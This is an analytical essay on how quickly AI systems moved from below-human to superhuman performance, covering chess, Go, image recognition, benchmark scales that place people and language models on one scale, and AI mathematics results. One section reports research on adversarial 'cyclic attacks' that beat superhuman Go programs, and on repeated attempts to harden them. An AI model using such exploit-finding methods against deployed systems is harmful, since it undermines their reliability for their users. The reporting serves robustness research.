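AlphaGo Zero is a version of AlphaGo that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It must have passed through the whole human range in that time, so its progress was gradual within one training run. The three days do not include the years DeepMind spent developing the method.

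How to define the human levels in image recognition is open to dispute. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, treats the annotator's 5.1% error rate as average human performance instead of trained performance. It counts half that rate as superhuman and twice that rate as beginner level. By these definitions, programs went from beginner to average between 2013 and 2015 and became superhuman in 2017.

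The intervals also matter for the weak-start claim, because not every task has a stage in which AI is worse than the average person. The length of that stage depends heavily on how well ordinary people do the task. In chess, the first program that could play a complete game already played like a beginner, if Moravec's figure is right. AI Impacts finds the same in StarCraft. An average adult knows little more than the rules of chess and is near the bottom of the scale, so programs spent almost no time below the average person, then took nearly half a century to reach the champion's level. In image recognition, at least fourteen years passed between the first successful systems and the untrained human level.

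### How far programs went above the best humans

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they surpassed the best human players. The top program's rating rose by about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when it reached 3,558. In 2006 Rybka, the first superhuman program, was rated only 51 points above Kasparov, then the highest-rated person, which implies an expected score of 57% against him. The best program of 2020 was 676 points above Carlsen's record rating, which implies an expected score of 98%. Carlsen has learned from AI, so the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs.

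In Go, programs extended their lead over humans much faster than in chess. Silver and Hassabis give approximate ratings of 3,100 for the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, 3,700 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, 4,800 for the one that beat Ke Jie and over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. A World Economic Forum article (2017) puts Ke Jie at about 3,700 and the final AlphaGo Zero at almost 5,200. The programs therefore went from matching the best human to leading by about 1,500 points in nineteen months. At their usual pace, chess programs would take over thirty years to gain that many points.

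The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie was about 1,100 Elo points above him, so he could expect to win about one game in 560. This apparently large overshoot reflects the gap between two versions that DeepMind showed the public, and the steps would have been smaller if it had also shown versions from in between. More hardware during play doesn't explain the rise, since the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 of Google's specialised chips and the later ones used four.

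The same trained network can also play within the human range or far above it, depending on how much it calculates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. When KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, its rating was about 2,738 points, the level of a weak professional. When it searched through 512 continuations before each move, its rating was about 4,500, over 600 points above the top human. Any comparison between a system and the best humans therefore has to specify how much computation the system may use.

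These ratings rest on long chains of inference. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, then estimated KataGo's strength from games among programs. Each step relies on rating differences adding up, so that if A is 300 points better than B, and B is 300 better than C, A should be 600 better than C.

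Some tasks leave little room for improvement beyond the best humans. Draughts programs reached perfect play in 2007, thirteen years after passing the best people, and could then improve only at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes. About 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, so a very low error rate partly reflects agreement with mistaken labels. Chess programs have not come close to any known upper limit.

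### Strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs

The assumption that leads add up fails badly for some opponents. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computers. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, a new adversary used a subtler method, the *cyclic attack*. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

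This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. Even when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. Under the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo and over 1,200 above the best human, so an amateur should have almost no chance. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one kind of mistake that KataGo makes and people don't.

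People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs.

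KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps per move, using a slightly different ring of stones.

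In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether more thorough repairs would last. They first attacked later KataGo versions, which had received over twice as much of this special training. A new cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search steps. Against the December 2023 version, they also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

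They next ran nine rounds of training, in each round training a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

The last repair Tseng and colleagues tried was to replace the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this made it misjudge large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer to play Go at roughly the level of the best humans. It still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack, so convolutional networks can't be the whole cause.

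None of the repairs made KataGo or its relatives as hard to fool as a person. They did make successful attacks harder to achieve, and attacks succeeded less often when the program searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against itself may never learn to defend against rings it would not build. They suggest finding new attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many of them, or training it against a varied population of opponents. Their tests don't cover KataGo versions released after May 2024.

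### From narrow programs to general models

Each of these programs does only one task, and the game programs also benefit from exact rules and a clear winner. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, which almost no ordinary job allows. AlphaGo Zero's three days are therefore a poor guide to how fast a general model would go from average to expert in medicine or law.

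The decades that chess took may overstate how long a general model would need to cross the human range. For most of that period, programmers wrote the rules for judging positions by hand, and an improvement in a chess program rarely helped with anything else. Progress was fastest in image recognition after 2012 and in Go after 2015, when researchers used neural networks that learn from examples. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-designed inputs of earlier versions. This suggests that the long crossing times partly reflect how long researchers needed to find a good learning method. Developers of general models already have one, so a general model could cross the human range on many tasks within a few years. Three tasks are too few to be sure of this, because computing power and investment also grew over the same decades.

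The early AlphaGo versions first learned from human games but still passed the best players with the help of self-play. This is consistent with the view that AI progress slows near human level because programs learn by imitating people. On that view, there should be little or no slowdown where a program can check its own answers, as it can in Go by continuing the game.

Weaknesses like the one the cyclic attack exploits may not be limited to games. Tseng and colleagues consider Go an unusually favourable case for building a program without them, because the best programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only place stones or pass. They expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. This particular weakness may come from self-play, which has a smaller role in training language models, but language models and image classifiers also fail badly on inputs designed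 to fool them. A general model could likewise beat experts on ordinary test questions and still make mistakes that a layperson would avoid. Copies with the same weights would share its weaknesses, so an attack developed against one would probably work against the others.

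## People and language models placed on one scale

Chess programs get ratings by playing opponents. Language models mostly take tests, and each test is useful for only a few years, because at first every model fails it and later every good model gets nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines dozens of these tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. A follow-up from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, places groups of people on the same scale. This makes it possible to estimate crossing times for general models instead of programs that play one game.

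### One number for each model

The method gives every model m a capability C_m, and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. If all benchmarks had the same slope, this would be the Elo formula in different units, with the benchmark as the opponent.

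Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so it should score σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.1)) = σ(−2), or about 12%. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, should score 49%, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting, at 2.65, should score 90%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, GPT-4 would score under 1%, GPT-4.5 would score 3% and GPT-5 would score 20%. The harder benchmark barely separates the two older models, but it leaves room to measure GPT-5's successors.

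Researchers know only the scores, so they estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a model at 2 is not twice as capable as a model at 1. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

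The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54. The capability numbers also predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), and on the fitted curve one extra unit corresponds to tasks about forty times as long.

Fitting a line with one bend shows progress speeding up from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 after it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the speed-up may come from the choice of tests, since Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method for detecting accelerations also wrongly found one in 38% of simulations that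 had none.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the paper's authors work, publishes an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses 41 benchmarks selected by Epoch AI and different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. The 90% interval for that score, 159.3 to 165.8, spans more than five months of progress, so the ranking of the top few models is uncertain.

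When Epoch AI released its capabilities index, the index had no human baseline and no value that stood for AGI, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI calls an index value "an abstract number" and offers curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores.

### People as test-takers

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added the missing baseline by treating groups of people as if they were models. It collected human scores on the same benchmarks from published studies and sorted them into *human tiers*, which serve as reference points. Average humans are mostly crowd workers, whom researchers pay small sums to do online tasks. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, domain experts have a doctorate or professional experience in the tested field, and top performers are the best people on record.

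| Tier | Capability | Human scores behind it | Best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | No date given |
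| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH Level 5 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

AI took 14 months to cover the 0.99 units from the average human to the skilled generalist, and 15 months to cover the next 1.00 units to the expert, a pace of about 0.07 units a month in both cases. The step from expert to top performer is 1.99 units, about twice the size of either earlier step. At the same pace, AI would take about 29 months to cover it, going from expert level in May 2025 to top-performer level in October 2027.

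On this scale, general models went from average to expert in under two and a half years, while chess programs took decades. The below-average stage ended around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before the public paid much attention, so most people have never used a chatbot from that stage.

The matching rates are not evidence that progress was steady, because the lab fitted a straight line to the three best models at each date, and a straight line always has a constant rate. The models themselves improved less evenly. GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, have almost the same value on Epoch's index (126.2 and 126.5), and the lab places Claude 3 Opus just above the skilled generalist. The first model at about the generalist's level may therefore have come out eleven months before the fitted line reached that level. If so, progress was a jump followed by a year with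 little change, although GPT-4's interval of 121 to 130 also allows other interpretations.

The projection for the top tier also uses a fast pace of 0.07 units a month, or 0.82 a year, well above the 0.69 a year that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024. At 0.69 a year, the last step would take nearly three years and end in spring 2028.

Epoch's newer figures suggest a similar delay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on Epoch's, so one unit equals about 24 points. The lab places the top performer 1.72 units above GPT-5, which would be about 191 on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would reach 191 in mid-2028. This calculation mixes three versions of the scale, so it is only a rough check, but it shows that the date can easily shift by most of a year.

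### How little the human tiers rest on

The lab's interval for the last crossing, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out the large uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale. That tier has only two scores. One comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who attempted a set of hard problems from school competitions. The other comes from the best player of GeoBench, a game of guessing where photographs were taken. In its later analysis, the lab moved the medallist down to the domain-expert tier.

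A score of 90% also gives only a rough idea of how far someone is above a test's difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it puts the test-taker 2.2 units above, while 95% puts them 2.9 units above. If the medallist had made half as many mistakes on such a test, their estimated level based on that score alone would have been about 0.7 units higher, which is almost eleven months of AI progress at the lab's pace.

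The other tiers have similar problems. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is an estimate by the exam's creators; nobody took the test to produce it. The committee's 79.6% in finance measures how often experts agreed with one another. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, but the formula doesn't adjust for guessing and counts the score as a small amount of knowledge. The lab's table also lists TriviaQA for the average human, although the lab says it removed that benchmark, so it is unclear whether the tier rests on two scores or three.

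The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks from the main analysis: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most test common sense or simple visual reasoning, which is easy for ordinary people and used to be hard for AI models. When the lab kept all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

The scale wrongly placed the average human above groups of experts because its formula measures difficulty by how badly AI models do. The average human therefore gets a lot of credit for solving puzzles that models fail. Nobody had recorded how experts do on the same puzzles, presumably because everyone knows they would do well, so the experts' position depends on graduate-level science questions, on which they make mistakes. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts score 100% wherever average people score above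 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human. The average human still ranked too high because there were no scores for average people on the hard tests.

Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable for comparing models with people on technical questions. But it discards many of the tasks on which the average person would do better than the models, so it is a poor way to test whether early general AI is less capable than an average person. One reader objected that models can't have passed the average human in any ordinary sense, since average humans are still employable. The lab replied that its claim covers only closed technical questions, and that real experts did score lower than the leading models on those.

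The lengths of the steps also depend on the choice of curve. Going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90% on an S-curve, but less than a quarter as much on a straight line. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the AI scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Switching curves would mostly preserve the order of the tiers but could change the distances between them. The claim that the last step is twice as long as the others is therefore much less secure than the claim that top performers are above experts. The same problem affects any claim that a system is "slightly" above a human genius on this scale.

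### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four separate abilities for each test-taker. Every benchmark has four weights, which express how much each ability counts towards the score:

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, a₁ to a₄ the benchmark's weights, d its difficulty, and g the score that guessing would give. Suppose a person has 2 points of puzzle-solving and 0 of scientific knowledge, while a model has the reverse. On a puzzle test with a puzzle-solving weight of 2 and a difficulty of 2, the person scores σ(2), or 88%, and the model σ(−2), or 12%, if guessing is no help. On a science test with the same difficulty and a weight of 2 on scientific knowledge, their scores swap, which could not happen if each had only a single capability number.

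The data are too sparse to determine so many quantities without further assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. When the lab ran the model without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of abilities. The lab therefore required that experts be rated at least as high as generalists in every ability, and committees at least as high as their members. It also assumed that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, was probably better than the one before, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities.

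The human tiers are in a sensible order because the lab required it. This requirement didn't improve the model's predictions of unseen scores, but the assumption about model families did. The full four-ability model predicted unseen scores far better than a single-number version fitted to the same benchmarks, which is good evidence that one number leaves out something important.

The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. In *scientific knowledge and reasoning*, the best models have probably passed every human tier (probability 0.85 to 0.95). On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. On a chemistry test about dangerous substances, the best model scored 80.9% and chemists with doctorates scored 43.3%. But every model since 2023 ranks above the human tiers in this ability, including models too weak to work as scientists. The lab concludes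 that these tests mainly reward broad recall. This favors models because they have read about all of chemistry, while a chemist knows only one part of it well.

In *fluid intelligence*, measured mostly by abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, the best models are probably above the average human and near the skilled generalist. If the recent trend stays linear, they will reach the domain expert by spring 2027 and the top performer by mid-2028. In *agentic capabilities*, the ability to work through long tasks, models reached the skilled generalist around the end of August 2026 and are projected to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. People still lead in the last ability, answering older question sets, but only because no recent model has been tested on them. The lab makes no forecast for this ability.

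These dates are less certain than they look because four of the ten runs settled on a different solution that describes the scores equally well. That solution places the human tiers 2.71 points lower on average in agentic capabilities and 0.71 points higher in fluid intelligence. If it is correct, models will soon be above every human tier at long tasks but are still below the average person at abstract puzzles. The data don't show which solution is correct, so it remains unclear whether AI has passed the average person in fluid intelligence.

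The agentic forecasts have the weakest human data. Only one of the human scores that the lab lists appears to come from a test of operating a computer. Computer science students who didn't know the software scored 72.4% on OSWorld. The positions of experts and committees on this ability must therefore depend heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists, which leaves the size of any gap unknown. Testing a few dozen experts on the same long tasks as the models would improve these forecasts more than any refinement of the statistics.

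Still, the four-ability version corrects the most misleading feature of the single scale, which is that it gives one date for AI passing the expert level. AI passed that level years ago in broad scientific recall but hasn't yet done so in abstract puzzles. The single scale's date of May 2025 falls in between because the scale averages over tests that people and models find difficult for different reasons.

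### Whether intelligence has a single order at all

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no scale can rank all intelligent systems from less to more intelligent without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and no system succeeds in all of them. To get a single number, someone has to sort the tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and choose a rule for combining the results. Other equally reasonable choices could give a very different number.

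The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person scores 90 at finding their way around a building and 40 in chemistry, while a robot scores 30 and 95. With equal weights the person wins by 65 to 62.5, but if chemistry counts for 60%, the robot wins by 69 to 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that abilities don't all rise and fall together, especially across species and kinds of machine, so the weight given to each ability matters. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but few people conclude that these models have human-level general intelligence. In people, doing well on such puzzles may go along with other abilities, but the same need not be true of other species or machines.

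Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument directly threatens the weak-start claim. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects and worse than people in others, with no stage at which it resembles a person overall. If intelligence had a single order, an AI that went from below human level to above it would have to pass through human level, just as a climber has to pass the three-quarter mark on any path to the summit. They argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they also warn that anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

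On one view, a single bizarre failure is weak evidence of a system's general ability. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack would reveal a blind spot without showing that its skill at Go is fake. The same caution applies to successes, so a high score on one kind of test doesn't justify confidence about other kinds.

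A defender of the single scale can point out that language models' abilities largely rise together. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, one capability number per model predicts those scores well, with an average R² of 0.81. There are exceptions, as Claude models do better than their number predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, where Gemini models do better than predicted. But the number is still a useful summary, just as a decathlon score is useful even though athletes differ in their best events.

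This defence works for comparisons among models, which have similar designs and training data, but is much weaker for comparisons between models and people. Eight benchmarks determined whether an average person ranked above or below an expert on the combined scale, and a sound measure of ability shouldn't be that sensitive.

A better reply is to accept that intelligence has no natural weights and take them from the purpose of the comparison. Statisticians do the same when they measure the cost of living, weighting the prices of bread and rent by what households actually buy. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace its accountants can weight tasks by the hours its accountants spend on them. A government worried about cyberattacks would choose different tasks and might rank the same models differently, but neither ranking would be arbitrary, because each is made for a specific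 purpose.

If a system is better than every person at every task on a list, it ranks higher no matter how the tasks are weighted. Definitions of superintelligence that require a system to beat the best humans in virtually all domains nearly meet this condition, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument mostly doesn't undermine them. The authors doubt that such a system will appear, since they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works so differently from a brain. That prediction about technology could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence has no single order.

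This reply gives less support to the weak-start claim, because the overall rating of a system with uneven abilities depends on how much each ability counts. Someone who fears that AI will help amateurs make chemical weapons should weight chemistry heavily, and by that measure the weak stage ended years ago. For someone who worries about AI running a company without supervision, long tasks matter most, and according to the lab, the models reached the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026.

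## Mathematics from school contests to open problems

Following a single field avoids the problems of a combined scale, and mathematics has human scores at most levels, from children's exercises to olympiads for the best teenagers. Above the olympiads, AI can be compared with humans only on problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

### From word problems to olympiad gold

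Three tests cover the lower part of the range. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of word problems for schoolchildren. MATH, published the same year, contains harder problems from American school competitions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), secondary-school students from around the world write proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

| Date | Best AI result | Human reference point |
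|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 55% on school word problems | Children aged 9 to 12: 60% |
| June 2022 | 50% on MATH | A doctoral student in computer science: 40% |
| March 2023 | 92% on school word problems | Skilled generalists: 96.8% |
| July 2024 | 28 of 42 points at the IMO (silver) | Gold medals started at 29 |
| September 2024 | 95% on MATH | A three-time IMO gold medallist: 90% |
| July 2025 | 35 of 42 points at the IMO (gold) | Gold medals started at 35 |
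| 2026 | Companies claimed 42 of 42 at the IMO | 7 of 666 contestants scored 42 |

The average adult presumably does better at word problems than a ten-year-old and worse than the skilled generalists. Language models passed the children's score in spring 2022, when a Google model reached 74%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to the generalists in March 2023. If AI passed the average adult between those dates, it took between 28 and 39 months to get from there to olympiad gold. Chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner to the top of the human range, though an IMO gold medallist is a gifted teenager and still far from the top in mathematics.

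AI did not go through the stages in quite the same order as people do. In June 2022, Google's model Minerva beat the doctoral student on competition problems while still getting about a fifth of the children's word problems wrong. The date when AI left the below-average stage therefore depends on which test one uses.

The seven points between the silver and gold results understate the progress from 2024 to 2025. The silver result came from two specialised Google DeepMind systems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, OpenAI's 2025 model was a general-purpose language model that kept to the contestants' time limit and had no internet access or other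 tools. OpenAI ran this test itself and had three former IMO medallists grade the proofs.

### What the olympiad bet settled

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected much smoother progress. To make their disagreement testable, each gave a probability that an AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

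Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence for his general view. He had given the outcome a probability of about 16% and Christiano about 8%, so it was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's account. Someone who had found the two views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's a weight of two thirds. The shift is small because Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. Christiano had written that losing might raise his own probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

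Both men had in effect bet on a date, and progress can come early and still be gradual. The best AI scores at the IMO in successive years were 28, 35 and 42, a gain of one problem a year, which looks about as gradual as possible. But no AI system came close to a medal in 2023, so the fastest progress probably came before the first of these scores.

Christiano did better on a second question. He estimated a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads, and in 2025 OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem six. Two members of the OpenAI team, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American that they saw the lack of an answer as progress, because earlier models would have made up a false proof.

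The gold medal surprised many other people too. The Decoder reports that prediction markets, which used slightly stricter rules, had put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 at under 20%. A month before the result, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs during training, a problem OpenAI evidently found a way around.

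### FrontierMath and its corrected problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains much harder questions, written by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, is at research level. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving all but one of the problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem, which no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

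These two percentages come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. A correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so the first score may have been too low. If 42% of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong and the 5% came entirely from the rest, the first model solved 5/0.58, or about 9%, of the sound problems. If Astra would have failed all seven dropped problems, it would still have solved 42 of 50, or 84%. Each adjustment removes at most a small part of the rise, which took fourteen months.

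Still, Tier 4 can't show that a model is better than the best mathematicians, because somebody had to know each answer to write the question. The questions come from so many specialised fields that no single person could answer them all. A model that gets nearly everything right therefore has more breadth than any mathematician, but not necessarily more depth. A correct final answer also earns credit even if the reasoning has gaps.

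First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, removed the second weakness by asking for complete proofs. It had ten problems that leading experts had already solved in their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of them had been open for years before the experts solved them. The company ran an internal model on all ten and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

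### Erdős problems under a fixed budget

An open problem has no known solution, so a correct one goes beyond what any mathematician has achieved on that question. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which people now collect and discuss on a website. One regular contributor, van Doorn, told Quanta Magazine that in the autumn of 2025 he was thinking, "Right now I'm still better at mathematics than an AI is." He hurried to finish his projects because he didn't expect that to last.

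By August 2026 OpenAI was claiming results on some of the best-known problems in the collection. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180, two conjectures about how many connections a network can have if it must avoid certain patterns. OpenAI says its model produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped write the papers and formalise the proofs.

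Epoch AI tested four models on 68 open Erdős problems, with a fixed budget for each model. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other three models solved none. This test is more informative about a model's success rate than any list of breakthroughs, because Epoch AI chose the problems in advance and counted the failures. Astra solved about 3% of the problems, but with so few successes its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 10%. The test also doesn't show that Astra is better than the other three, because if all four models were equally good and the two successes fell among them at random, a single model would get both about a quarter of the time.

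A low solve rate also doesn't show that a model is below genius level, because the best number theorist alive might solve none of the 68 problems in the same time. Nobody has run that comparison. Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have resisted serious attempts for decades, while others are open mainly because hardly anybody has looked at them.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids with viscosity, or internal friction. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included them among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each solution. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that its AI agents had proved that this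 can happen.

With suitable units, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, and ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite at time 1 and calculate the force f that would produce it, but normally that force becomes infinite too. The prize problem requires f to stay smooth, so the terms on the left have to grow without limit and still cancel almost perfectly.

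In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University, explain how the proof achieves this. The proof starts from a shrinking vortex whose top speed is at least c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time, 1 − t, falls to a hundredth of its previous value, this bound rises slightly more than tenfold. The total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs this vortex, but the vortex doesn't quite satisfy the equations and leaves a large unbalanced stress in a ring around the axis.

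The proof cancels that stress with *pulses*, rapid waves inside the ring. A wave of the form cos(Nφ) averages to zero, but its square averages to one half. The pulses therefore add almost nothing to the average velocity, yet they carry momentum, because momentum transport depends on products of velocities. With the right amplitudes and directions, this transport exactly cancels the stress. The vortex first amplifies each pulse, and viscosity then damps it. The pulses leave smaller errors, which the proof reduces through repeated corrections until the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of the singularity.

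OpenAI's result answers the official question but leaves open the version that many people would find more natural. The official problem has four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B say that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, A in unbounded space and B in a repeating box. Statements C and D say that a flow with a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, but *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that the unforced problem remains open. OpenAI does claim a singularity without an outside force for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

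People made several important decisions during the project. OpenAI started it on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. When one group solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about the Euler solution. They also used software to collect each group's best ideas and passed these to the others. The successful group, about 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. During this time OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version, so the reported ability is that of a model that was still improving.

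### How far mathematicians have confirmed it

OpenAI's agents also translated the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. If it is, a proof that passes Lean's check is very strong evidence that the theorem is true.

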